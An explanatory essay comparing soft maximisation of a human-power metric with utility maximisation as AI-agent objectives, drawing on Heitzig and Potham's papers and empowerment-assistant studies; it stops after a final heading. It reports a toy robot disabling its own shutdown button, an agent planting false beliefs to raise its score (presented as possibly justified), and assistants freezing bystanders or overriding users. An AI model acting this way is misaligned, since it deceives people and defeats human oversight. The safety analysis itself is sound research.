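# Softly maximising an intrinsic reward instead of fully maximising a utility function: is it a safer objective for AI agents?

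## The two objectives and the ideas behind them

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Its designers have to express that goal in a form the system can compute with. The standard form is a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The agent tries to make this number as high as possible on average. If the function leaves out something people care about, an agent that fully maximises it may destroy that thing.

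Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, proposed a different objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Their agent uses its own model of the world to estimate how much power the humans around it have, meaning how many different goals they could reliably attain. It then favours actions that increase this power, without always taking the one that increases it most. They conclude, in what they call a cautious judgement, that such an agent might be safer than one built directly on a utility function. The proposal differs from the standard design in both what the agent scores and how strongly it maximises that score, and either difference could explain a gain in safety.

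### Agents, rewards and world models

Heitzig and Potham tested their idea on a small grid of cells with one robot, one human, a key and a locked door that the human cannot open. A *state* is a full description of this world at one moment, including where the robot and the human stand, where the key is and whether the door is open. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as stepping to a neighbouring cell or picking up the key. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the action the robot takes or the probability that it takes each action.

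A *world model* is the agent's model of how the world, including people, responds to its actions. It lets the agent plan by comparing possible courses of action before taking any. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses chess to show the difference between planning and acting without it. One program searches a tree of continuations, while a trained network proposes a move at once. The paper also describes the kind of world model that Heitzig and Potham assume. Its "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it with honest probabilities, but would take no actions of its own. Bengio and colleagues offer it as an alternative to agents and a check on them, whereas Heitzig and Potham propose an agent that uses such a model to plan.

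A *reward* is a number that the agent receives or computes at each step, and the *return* is the sum of all future rewards. Designers usually discount the return, so that later rewards count for less. The robot on the grid had a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a benefit ten steps away kept about 90 per cent of its weight, and a detour to fetch the key was worthwhile. With a factor of 0.5, the same benefit would have kept about a thousandth of its weight.

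Rewards can come from outside the agent. For example, a designer could give the robot one point whenever the human stands on the green square, the human's actual goal on the grid. Heitzig and Potham gave their robot no such points and no information about the green square. The robot treated every open cell as a possible human goal and scored a state higher when the human could reach more cells from it. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

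They call this an *intrinsic reward*. In much of machine learning, the phrase refers to a curiosity bonus that an agent gets for finding something new. Here it means only that the agent computes the reward from its world model, using a formula that people still write. Bengio and colleagues worry about reward tampering, where an agent takes control of the mechanism that gives it rewards. An agent that scores states with its own model has no outside mechanism to take over, but its scores are only as good as the model. Training might produce a world model that is convenient but wrong, for instance one that overestimates how well people cope with the options the robot gives them. Heitzig and Potham call this fault "wishful thinking".

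### Hard and soft maximisation

Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so an agent needs a way to score a gamble. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian explain in *Expected Utility Maximization* that the usual way is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A trade that earns 100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 60.

*Hard maximisation* means always choosing the action with the highest expected score. Offered that trade or a sure gain of 59, a hard maximiser always takes the trade, however small the margin. *New paper*, a 2015 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a stock-trading agent whose utility function counts only winnings. Such an agent has no reason to avoid a trade that also crashes the market, and would choose it for one extra point of expected profit.

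*Soft maximisation* means choosing actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. The softness parameter, β, sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. Heitzig and Potham measure power in bits, where one bit corresponds to a sure choice between two goals. Under the rule in their later paper, each extra bit makes an action 2^β times as likely. If three actions score 3, 2 and 1 bits, an agent with β = 0 ignores the scores and picks each action a third of the time. At β = 1 it picks them 57, 29 and 14 per cent of the time. At β = 5 it picks the best action 97 per cent of the time and the worst about once in a thousand choices. The agent becomes a hard maximiser as β goes to infinity, but at any finite β it still has some chance of choosing even a terrible action.

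### What "safer" means

In this debate, "safer" means less likely to cause extreme or irreversible harm when the metric or the world model is wrong. The *metric* is what the agent uses to score outcomes, and it captures only part of the *true value*, which is what the agent's designers care about. If the metric matched the true value and the model predicted perfectly, hard maximisation would be the best policy and any softness would only make the results worse. The argument for softness therefore depends on the metric or the model being wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe how a small ambiguity in the instructions, which matters little with a weak planner, can lead to disaster when a strong planner finds and exploits it. *Over-optimisation* means pushing a metric so far that the true value falls.

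Some harms do not depend on a mistake of this kind. If the robot locks the human in, the human can reach fewer cells and the score drops, so a robot that maximises more strictly avoids this harm more reliably. But if the world model wrongly shows a rotten staircase as sound, opening the way to it raises the score, and the human falls through. The metric can also miss something that matters even when the model is right. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes the choice of β as a trade-off between the risk of actions that disempower people according to the metric and the risk of actions that only seem to empower them. A softer agent takes more actions of the first kind, and the hope is that it takes fewer of the second.

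### Where the proposal came from

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, described the *quantilizer*, an agent that has a utility function but deliberately stops short of maximising it. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top slice. MIRI's announcement reports that an agent drawing from the top tenth can cause at most ten times the expected harm of following the base distribution. According to the same announcement, the approach depends on a good base distribution, and quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions already tend to turn out very well or very badly.

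Heitzig first tried to do without maximisation. He led SatisfIA, a research project founded on the view that maximising an objective function is unsafe unless the function perfectly matches what people want. Its agents instead have to satisfy constraints, called aspirations. An agent told to bring home about fourteen apples has no reason to choose a plan that yields a million. Heitzig started publishing the project's results in March 2024, in the series *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024). According to the series' *Informal introduction*, the team had first worked with learning algorithms, but switched to planning on a world model after finding that most of its difficulties came from the learning and had little to do with aspirations. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), a technical paper that followed in August,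 connects this work to Taylor's. With a single criterion, a small change in how the algorithm passes aspirations from one step to the next makes the agent behave like a quantilizer.

Heitzig and Potham's paper, submitted on 31 July 2025, keeps the planning on a world model but brings back the objective function. SatisfIA dealt with imperfect objectives by no longer maximising them. Heitzig and Potham instead choose an objective whose pursuit should do less damage, and have the agent pursue it softly. Their objective builds on "empowerment", a measure Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, based on how much information an actor's choices carry about what happens next. Other researchers later built assistants that try to raise empowerment for a single person. Heitzig and Potham replaced the measure with one that counts attainable goals, and extended it to whole populations.

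Their successor paper of August 2026 concentrates on theory and leaves large-scale computation and experiments to a companion paper. Heitzig and Potham start from explicit axioms, such as that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total, and prove which formulas the axioms allow. Their working hypothesis is that an agent that forms no beliefs about what people want might still be useful as well as safe.

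### How strong the safety claim is

The claim is modest. In 2025 it was a "cautious assessment" that softly maximising human power "might" be a beneficial objective and safer than direct utility-based ones. The abstract of the 2026 paper omits this comparison, but the conclusion keeps it, again with "might".

The supporting evidence consists of reasoning about a few stylised situations and, in the 2025 paper, the robot on the grid. The 2026 paper contains proofs, but most of them show that anyone who accepts certain axioms must use a certain formula, and the rest show what the agent would do in toy models with one human and a few actions. No theorem in either paper shows that an agent in the real world would avoid catastrophe. Some of the toy results are also worrying. For example, in most versions of one model, the robot disables the button that would destroy it. Both papers recommend thorough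 red-teaming, in which independent people deliberately try to make the design fail.

The closest thing to a guarantee applies to an agent that *fully* maximises the metric, not to the soft one. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a seminar talk with the same title as the first paper, Heitzig said that such an agent would be "guaranteed" (his quotation marks) not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its world model and the paper's definition of power. He proposed softening because either the model or the definition may be wrong. The soft agent thus loses whatever formal assurance the fully maximising one had, but gains some protection against mistakes that nobody can list beforehand. How much protection it gains is an open question.

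### Four choices, taken separately

Heitzig and Potham's objective bundles four design choices, and a designer can adopt any of them without the others.

The most visible choice is what to measure, but a designer who chooses human power does not have to maximise it, softly or otherwise. Heitzig and Potham mention that it could instead serve as a constraint, where the agent pursues some other objective but long-term human power must not fall.

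The next idea is *bounding*, which means keeping a quantity between a fixed minimum and maximum. In the power metric, a person's ability to attain any one goal lies between 0 and 1. This rules out "utility monsters", hypothetical beings whose enormous utility outweighs everybody else's. A designer can confine an ordinary utility function to the same range, so bounding is not unique to the power metric.

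The metric is also *decomposable* into separate terms for goals, people and moments, so an engineer can compute and inspect each one alone. Welfare economists have long added up individual utilities in a similar way, and the 2026 paper uses several of their axioms.

Softening is the last step and can be applied to any score. Taylor applied a version of it to utility functions ten years before the power metric existed. Setting β to infinity removes the softening and makes Heitzig and Potham's agent a hard maximiser, without changing the metric. They do this in a proof about when the robot should bind itself to a promise.

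Leaving bounding and decomposition aside for the moment, the choice of metric and the choice of softness give four kinds of agent.

| | Hard choice | Soft choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility function** | The standard expected-utility maximiser, such as the trading agent that ignores a market crash | Taylor's quantilizer, or any other agent that picks at random with a lean towards high utility |
| **Human-power metric** | An agent that always takes the action with the highest power score; Heitzig's conditional "guarantee" applies to this one | The agent that Heitzig and Potham propose |

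Comparing two agents in the same column isolates the effect of the metric, and comparing two in the same row isolates the effect of softness. The safety claim, on its most natural reading, compares the bottom-right agent with the top-left one, which changes both at once. A power metric is usually also bounded, which adds a third change, so a fair test of the metric would compare it with a bounded utility function. The runs on the grid do not settle the matter, because all five used the power metric with the same final value of β. They do not show whether a hard-maximising version of the robot would have behaved worse or only fetched the key a little more reliably.

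## Choosing what the agent is rewarded for

An agent's designer has to choose a score before deciding how strongly the agent should maximise it. Two of the four main candidates describe what people want. The designer can write a utility function by hand, or the agent can learn one from people's behaviour. The other two measure what people are able to do, either by how much their actions influence the world or by how many goals they could attain.

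### What people want and what they can do

A hand-written utility function is the easiest to inspect. The designer can read, test and correct it, and it may be all the agent needs for a narrow task with few side effects. Its weakness is that the designer can leave things out, as in the stock-trading example.

An *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, is meant to fill such gaps by observation. The agent and a person share one utility function, but only the person knows it, so the agent has to infer it from what the person does. If the inference succeeds, the agent can help with what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham object that the method assumes a true utility function that behaviour can reveal, while real goals change and the same behaviour often fits several of them. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) add that, in practice, the agent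 may have a wrong model of how people act, or the person's real goal may be missing from its list of candidates. In their example, a robot operates four doors for someone who wants to go through door C. If the robot wrongly infers door B, it opens B and the person is stuck.

Learning from users' approval also carries a risk. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, presents large-scale evidence that conversations with them can disempower users. It warns that a system trained for short-term satisfaction may learn behaviour that disempowers people in the long run.

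The third candidate is *empowerment* in the sense of Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. It treats the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions as the messages sent and the later state as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the maximum number of bits of information the later state can contain about the actions. A choice between two doors gives 1 bit if they lead to different rooms and 0 bits if they lead to the same room. In the four-door example, door A is too small for the person and door D leads to the same place as C. A robot that raises empowerment therefore opens B and C, and the person can go where they like without the robot having to guess where that is.

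Heitzig and Potham's metric, the fourth candidate, also requires no guessing. They replaced channel capacity because it has no clear meaning in terms of attaining goals, which they consider a central part of power. Channel capacity also ignores people's mistakes.

### From goals to bits

Heitzig and Potham build their measure of one person's power in three steps. First, they define a *goal* as a set of states. The goal of being in the kitchen, for example, is the set of all states in which the person is there. The list of possible goals has to be broad enough that every state satisfies at least one.

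The second step gives each goal a *capability*, C, between 0 and 1. If the present state already satisfies the goal, C is 1. Otherwise, C is the person's discount factor times the expected value of C one step later. This makes C the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. With the grid's discount factor of 0.99, a goal ten steps away has C = 0.90 if the person is certain to reach it and 0.45 if the chance is 50%. The axioms for this step do not fully determine the formula, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest version that fits.

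The averages come from the agent's world model, which predicts what this person would do if they had this goal, and what other people and the agent itself would do. C therefore measures what a person with ordinary habits and errors would achieve, which might be less than an ideal reasoner would achieve in the same position.

The third step adds up the capabilities:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …), with ζ greater than 1.

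The quantity I is the person's power in bits. Because of the logarithm, the bits from independent choices add. Someone who can choose freely among four meals and, separately, among eight films has 32 combinations, or 5 bits, with 2 from the meal and 3 from the film. The exponent ζ expresses a preference for reliability. It follows from an axiom under which power rises when some capability moves from a harder goal to an easier one.

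The effect of ζ shows up in a comparison between two certain options and two coin tosses. With two certain options, two goals have C = 1, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, and power is 1 bit. Now suppose the person can only choose which of two coins to toss, and each coin decides between two outcomes of its own. Four goals then have C = ½. For ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so power is 0 bits. With ζ = 1 the sum would be 2, and the metric would not distinguish the coin tosses from the certain options. (These sums, like most of Heitzig and Potham's own examples, leave out the goals that the present state already satisfies. The full metric includes at least one, so it never gives an individual less than 0 bits.)

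Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 mainly for its symmetry. With four possible outcomes, a person who can bring about any of them at will has 2 bits. If one outcome is certain regardless of what they do, they have 0 bits. If all four are equally likely and the person has no influence, the sum is 4 × (¼)² = ¼, and its base-2 logarithm gives −2 bits. The scale thus runs from 2 bits under full human control to −2 bits under pure chance, symmetric about zero.

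One debatable consequence of this choice is that a person who can pick which coin to toss scores 0 bits, the same as a person whose future is fixed. Only the first has any influence over events, and channel capacity reflects this difference by giving them 1 bit and 0 bits respectively. An agent with ζ = 2 would be indifferent between the two situations, and with a larger ζ it would prefer the fixed future. A designer who wants to protect influence itself, even over risky outcomes, would need to keep ζ below 2.

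### Why the agent need not know anyone's goal

The sum runs over every possible goal, and for each one the agent works out how well the person would do if that were their goal. The sum therefore includes whatever the person wants now and whatever they may want later. An agent in an assistance game has to keep a probability for each candidate goal and revise it as it watches the person. Heitzig and Potham's agent doesn't use these probabilities, so it avoids errors in estimating them.

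This also removes one motive for manipulation. If an agent is rewarded for satisfying a person's current goal, it can gain by talking them into an easier one. The power metric counts both goals before and after the conversation, so changing the person's mind does not by itself change the score.

The agent still needs to know a good deal about people. It must predict what someone would do *if* they had a given goal, including their habits, their mistakes and the social norms they expect others to follow. It also needs a list of possible goals, which Heitzig and Potham hope to draw from language models, since these contain general information about what humans want and nobody would have to collect data on particular individuals. The agent's design removes errors about a person's actual goal, but not errors in the behaviour model or the list.

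### How many options to offer

The difference between the power metric and channel capacity is easiest to see when an agent decides how many options to give someone. Suppose it can offer any number k, and each option leads with certainty to a different goal. The person usually picks the right option but sometimes slips. Heitzig and Potham describe this with a rationality parameter, β_h, which makes the right option e^β_h times as likely as any particular wrong one. At β_h = 2 the factor is about 7.4. The probability of picking correctly is then

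p = e^β_h / (e^β_h + k − 1).

Each of the k goals has capability p, so the person's power is log₂(k × p^ζ). A further option adds a term to the sum but lowers p for all the others. At the best menu size these effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives e^β_h + k − 1 = ζk, and so

k ≈ (e^β_h − 1) / (ζ − 1).

For β_h = 2 and ζ = 2 this comes to 6.4, and the best whole number is 6. With six options the person picks correctly 60 per cent of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With two options they are right 88 per cent of the time but have only 0.63 bits. With twenty they are right 28 per cent of the time and have 0.65 bits, about the same as with two. Channel capacity, which assumes that the person makes no mistakes, would rise from 1 bit for two options to 2.6 for six and 4.3 for twenty. An agent that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options as long as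 it could.

The formula is sensitive to β_h, the person's rationality. The best menu has two options when β_h is 1 and nineteen when it is 3, so a modest error in estimating β_h can produce a useless or overwhelming menu. Even with the best menu at β_h = 2, the person ends up with the wrong option four times in ten. If that is too often, a designer can raise ζ to 3, which cuts the menu to three options and the error rate to about 21 per cent.

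The two measures also treat a person's knowledge differently. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot secretly plans to do A after one button and B after the other, the buttons determine the outcome, so channel capacity is 1 bit. But a person who does not know which button leads to which task can only guess, so each goal has C = ½ and, with ζ = 2, power is −1 bit. Labelling the buttons raises power to 1 bit for a person who reliably uses the labels but leaves channel capacity unchanged, so only the power metric gives the robot a reason to label them.

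Power and channel capacity are closely related when the person is perfectly rational. Heitzig and Potham prove that in a one-step choice where each outcome is a separate goal, power is at least as large as channel capacity when ζ = 1. For larger ζ, power is at least as large as a version of channel capacity that subtracts a penalty for leftover randomness. The inequality can fail if the person makes mistakes.

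### Assistants that try to empower people

The two papers report tests of the goal-attainment metric only on the small grid with the key and the door. Most of the experimental evidence on empowering assistants comes from tests of related information-theoretic metrics. None of these experiments compared hard with soft maximisation, so they are evidence only about which metric to choose.

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. An assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. They ran 100 trials for each starting position and counted a trial as failed after 1,000 steps. When the person started in the centre, surrounded by four blocks, goal inference succeeded every time if the assistant considered only two goals and one was right. Success fell to 55 per cent if the true goal was not among the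 two, and to 50 per cent if every cell was a candidate. The assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it and gave no further clues, so the trial failed. Empowerment succeeded in every trial but took longer, averaging 4.8 steps against 2.6 for goal inference at its best.

They also had twenty people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a marked site. A software copilot that did not know where the site was helped them steer. Each participant flew 50 rounds with a copilot rewarded only for successful landings and 50 with one that also received a small empowerment bonus. The success rate was 17 per cent without the bonus and 33 per cent with it. Computing channel capacity was too slow for live play, so the bonus used the spread of the positions that the craft reached in ten random simulations as a proxy.

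When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The bonus favoured hovering because the craft could still reach many places, which it couldn't do once it landed. This is a simple case of over-optimisation. In theory, the goal-attainment metric should do better. If the possible goals include landing at each site, a copilot that never allows a landing reduces the capability for all of those goals to zero.

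*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made the approach practical for larger problems. It replaced channel capacity with *effective empowerment*, the amount of information a person's actual behaviour carries about later states. Channel capacity depends instead on the most informative way the person *could* act. A neural network can learn to estimate effective empowerment from recorded behaviour. The resulting assistant outperformed earlier methods on harder versions of the block grid and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

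They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on how well people do by their own standards, averaged over the goals they might have. The proof assumes these goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. Human goals are not spread evenly, so the theorem does not show that empowerment helps with the goals people actually have.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help people write code. When a programmer types boilerplate, each next word is easy to predict and so carries little information about where the program is going. An assistant can empower the programmer by writing that part and stopping when the programmer has a real decision to make. They cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate how predictable the following text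 was. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation that stayed above a chosen level of predictability. The method needed no user ratings and no guess about the program's purpose.

In simulation, with another language model playing the programmer, the trained assistants raised the success rate on 554 programming problems by an average of 192 per cent over a conventionally fine-tuned baseline. A double-blind study with 18 human programmers gave more modest results. In that study, 78 per cent said they would rather use the empowering assistant. The participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent for the alternative, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long.

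The human study compared the new assistant with an untrained model whose suggestions had a fixed maximum length. Participants may have liked the new assistant simply because it was brief, which a designer could achieve without a theory of empowerment. The training rule is also a rough approximation, since it uses only the predictability of the next stretch of text and ignores the programmer's longer-term options. Still, the study shows that a designer can build a useful assistant from a measure of human influence without modelling anyone's preferences.

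All these assistants served one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander whom the assistant was not instructed to help, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first circulated as *When Empowerment Disempowers*). They generated 400 small grids with movable boxes and trained four kinds of assistant, from one that could only push neighbouring boxes to one that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. They then compared the bystander's empowerment under each trained assistant with that under an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander had less empowerment under the trained assistant.

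| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for inferring and serving the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Despite the original title, empowerment did less damage than goal inference in every row, although the first two differences are too small to be statistically reliable. The last row shows the most striking difference. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and learned to freeze the bystander. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so freezing brought little benefit. But empowerment also caused its own kinds of harm. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not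 pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run.

Some of the harm was a failure to help. In one grid the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant had no reason to move the box. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident, so leaving it there counted as disempowerment.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of 106 grids where the ordinary assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's results got significantly worse. Heitzig and Potham's objective also counts everyone, with a formula that favours the weakest. But it can protect only those whom the world model represents as people, so anyone the model leaves out is as unprotected as the bystander was with the ordinary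 assistant.

### How the goals are counted

A metric that counts goals depends on how someone divides the world into goals. Suppose a robot can unlock one of two rooms. In the first, a person can see a doctor, and in the second, they can sit on any of eight chairs. If the list contains one goal for the doctor and one for each chair, the second room is worth 3 bits and the first is worth 0. Under one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to, so the doctor cannot get extra weight. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a designer could cause this distortion by accident and that someone with an interest in the result could cause it on purpose.

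Their main remedy is to drop the separate list and make every state of the world model a possible goal. Nobody can then add chairs to the list, and the computation becomes simpler because the power of a state follows directly from the power of the states after it. But the bias returns if the world model distinguishes eight positions in one room and only one in the other. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham had rejected the similar idea of using single final states as goals, partly because such goals would work badly when someone refined the model. The 2026 paper lists the model's level of detail among what independent testers should examine.

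Another remedy is to weight the goals. The 2025 supplement considers giving more plausible goals a larger weight, and the 2026 paper suggests letting the agent learn the weights from what people do. A designer could adjust the speed of learning to get anything between an agent that only empowers people and an ordinary assistant that pursues inferred goals. Weighting would solve the problem of the chairs, but the agent would again need beliefs about people's goals, which the metric was meant to avoid. Some weighting seems hard to avoid in a general-purpose agent, because without it a trivial choice counts as much as a vital one.

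### False beliefs that raise the score

The metric rewards the agent when people attain their goals, whether or not they understand their situation. People sometimes do better with false beliefs, which gives the agent a reason to create those beliefs. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two fully rational people, each of whom can cooperate or defect. If both defect, each has a 1/6 chance of attaining their goal. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance. If only one cooperates, the cooperator has a 1/3 chance and the defector is certain to succeed.

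Each person's best move depends on what they expect the other to do. It is better to cooperate if the other defects, because the chance is 1/3 instead of 1/6, and to defect if the other cooperates, because the chance is 1 instead of 3/4. If both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects. The robot in the example cannot change these chances and can only decide what each person believes about the other.

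The agent's reward falls as a penalty rises. With ζ = 2 and the 2025 paper's rule for combining values across people, the penalty is found by adding 1/C² for the two people and raising the sum to a power slightly above 1. The table leaves out this exponent, which does not change the order.

| What they believe | What they do | Chances of success | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | One cooperates, one defects | 1/3 and 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
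| Each expects the other to defect | Both cooperate | 3/4 and 3/4 | 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6 |
| Each expects the other to cooperate | Both defect | 1/6 and 1/6 | 36 + 36 = 72 |

The robot does best by convincing each person that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and each succeeds more often than they expected. Heitzig and Potham say that the larger total benefit might justify the deception. However, the deception lowers one person's chance of success from certainty to 3/4, and that person might object.

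Maximising softly offers almost no protection here, because the deception increases the metric. If nothing else were at stake, an agent following Heitzig and Potham's rule with the settings they used on the grid, including β = 5, would choose this deception about 99 per cent of the time. Even at β = 1, it would do so about 60 per cent of the time. A designer who objects to the deception has to change the metric.

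Heitzig and Potham propose to do that with an extra penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the agent's own model predicts. In the example, the agent would be penalised for the double deception but not if people's beliefs were true. The agent would also have a reason to share what it knows about how others are likely to act. Heitzig and Potham have not said how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, deception still increases the agent's reward whenever the gain in power is large enough. The penalty also covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, so an agent could still increase its reward by misleading people about the physical world wherever a false belief led them to better choices.

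## Bounding the metric and adding it up over people and time

The power measure I applies to one person at one moment. Most actions affect several people over time and have uncertain results, so the agent needs a rule that turns many values of I into one score. Heitzig and Potham's rule combines these values first across people, then across moments, then across possible futures.

| What the step combines | Result | Formula | Effect of the parameters |
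|---|---|---|---|
| People at one moment | Present power, P | P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI)) | A larger ξ protects the least powerful more |
| Moments in one possible future | Trajectory value, T | T = −log₂ (sum over moments of γ_r^k × 2^(−ηP)), where k counts steps from now | A larger η favours steady power over time; a γ_r closer to 1 gives the distant future more weight |
| Possible futures | Long-term power, L | L = −log₂ (average of 2^(−ρT)) | A larger ρ favours predictable results |

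All three formulas convert power into a penalty that shrinks as power grows, add or average the penalties, and convert the result back into bits. With ξ = 1, the penalty is 1 for a person with no choice, ½ for a person with one binary choice, and ⅛ for a person with eight sure options.

### Adding up over people

The axioms for P almost completely determine its form. P must not depend on which person has which level of power, and a comparison between two distributions of power must not depend on people whose power is the same in both. Together with continuity and the rule that more power is better, these requirements make P a function of a sum with one term per person.

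A further axiom requires that the ranking of situations stay the same when every goal is delayed equally. Assuming such a delay multiplies everyone's capabilities by the same discount factor, everyone loses the same number of bits. Only three kinds of curve satisfy this axiom: a straight line, an exponential that gets steeper, and an exponential that levels off. Adding either of two more axioms leaves only the last. One is the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, under which moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. The other requires that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who is equally powerful.

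The levelling curve protects a person's last choice. Suppose Anna and Ben have one bit each and ξ = 1, so their penalties add up to ½ + ½ = 1. If the agent takes away Anna's only choice, her penalty alone rises to 1. Ben's penalty stays above 0 however much power he gains, so the total is above 1 and therefore worse than before. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that if k other people start with one bit each, no gain to them can justify taking one person's last bit as long as k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

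With ξ = 1, the value they chose in 2025, this stops the agent from taking Anna's last choice to benefit one other person, but not to benefit two. If Anna and two others start with one bit each, the total penalty is 1.5. Taking Anna's choice and giving each of the others five options lowers the penalty to 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, so the agent would do it. Protecting Anna's choice regardless of how much everyone else gains takes a ξ of about 10 in a town of 1,000 people, and about 33 in a world of eight billion. But a ξ of 33 also has absurd results. To give one powerless person a tenth of a bit, the agent would cut a billion people from four options to two.

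Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. The aversion is much milder for people who have plenty of options. In 2025 they calculated that, with ξ = 1, taking one option from someone who has many can be worthwhile if another person with equally many gains two. If the other person starts with twice as many, they must gain five.

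The same curve determines how the agent divides resources. Suppose it has four units to split between two people, and each unit gives its owner one bit. An equal split gives a total penalty of ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, while giving everything to one person gives 1 + 1/16, so the agent splits equally. Heitzig and Potham consider this linear relation between resources and bits plausible for money, since people can pay others to make independent choices on their behalf. Diminishing returns would make the case for an equal split even stronger.

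The exception is a resource with strongly increasing returns, such as a medicine that does little in half doses. Suppose m units give a person m² bits and there is only one unit. Splitting it equally between two people gives each a quarter of a bit, for a total penalty of 1.68. Giving it all to one person lowers the penalty to 1.50, so the agent does that. In general, the agent may favour an unequal split when each additional unit reduces the penalty by more than the one before. In this example, raising ξ to 4 makes the agent prefer the equal split.

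### Adding up over time and possible futures

The agent's reward for one step is the negative of the population's penalty, raised to the power η:

reward = −(sum over people of 2^(−ξI))^η.

The exponent η controls how strongly the agent avoids ups and downs over time. In the example from 2025, two people live through two moments. In one history, one person has 1 bit and the other has 2, and then they swap. In the other, both have 1 bit and then 2. Heitzig and Potham want the agent to prefer the first history, in which the total is steadier. Without discounting, both histories have a penalty of 1.5 when η = 1. When η = 2, the steadier history has a penalty of 1.125 and the other 1.25. The desired preference therefore requires η above 1, and the robot on the grid used 1.1. The 2026 axioms allow any positive η, but below 1 the preference reverses.

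The discount factor γ_r sets how much later moments count. The grid robot uses 0.99 per step, and whether that is far-sighted depends on how much time a step represents.

Most of the axioms for time resemble those for people, but the order of moments also matters. Adding the same opening moment to two histories must not change which is better, and power should count for more if it comes sooner. Heitzig and Potham again arrive at three possible curves and choose the one that levels off, because it gives the agent a reason to keep power steady. One of their axioms arguably rules out the other two curves anyway. It requires that adding a final moment in which everyone has unlimited power changes nothing, but under those curves it would make the score infinite.

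The last parameter, ρ, sets how the agent treats uncertainty about the total penalty. Suppose one plan has a certain penalty of 10, and another has equal chances of 5 or 15. With ρ = 1, the agent compares average penalties and is indifferent. With ρ = 2, it compares the averages of the squared penalties, 100 and 125, and chooses the certain plan. The axioms also allow an agent that prefers uncertainty, so the designers are choosing to make it averse.

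### What the bounds rule out

Individual power never falls below 0 bits, so each person's penalty lies between 0 and 1. With N people, the reward therefore lies between −N^η and 0. For 100 people and η = 1.1, the minimum is about −158 per step. If a designer leaves out goals that the present state already satisfies, power can be negative and the minimum reward is lower. For example, someone facing pure chance among four outcomes then has −2 bits of power and, with ξ = 1, a penalty of 4.

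The ceiling at 0 keeps any one person from dominating the total. If Anna and Ben have one bit each, giving Ben unlimited power lowers the total penalty from 1 to ½ at best. Giving each of them a second bit also lowers it to ½.

The ceiling also makes long shots unattractive. Imagine an agent that maximises the expected number of a person's options, without any bound. If the person has eight options, the agent would risk them all for a one-in-a-million chance of ten million. Under the bounded penalty with ξ = η = 1, the person's eight options already bring the penalty down to ⅛. Unlimited power could remove only that last eighth, while losing every choice would raise the penalty to 1. The agent would therefore take the gamble only if the chance of losing were below 12.5 per cent. (The floor has a less welcome effect, because it limits how heavily any catastrophe can count.)

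An ordinary utility function put through the same curve would give the same protection against dominance and long shots.

### The last fraction of a per cent

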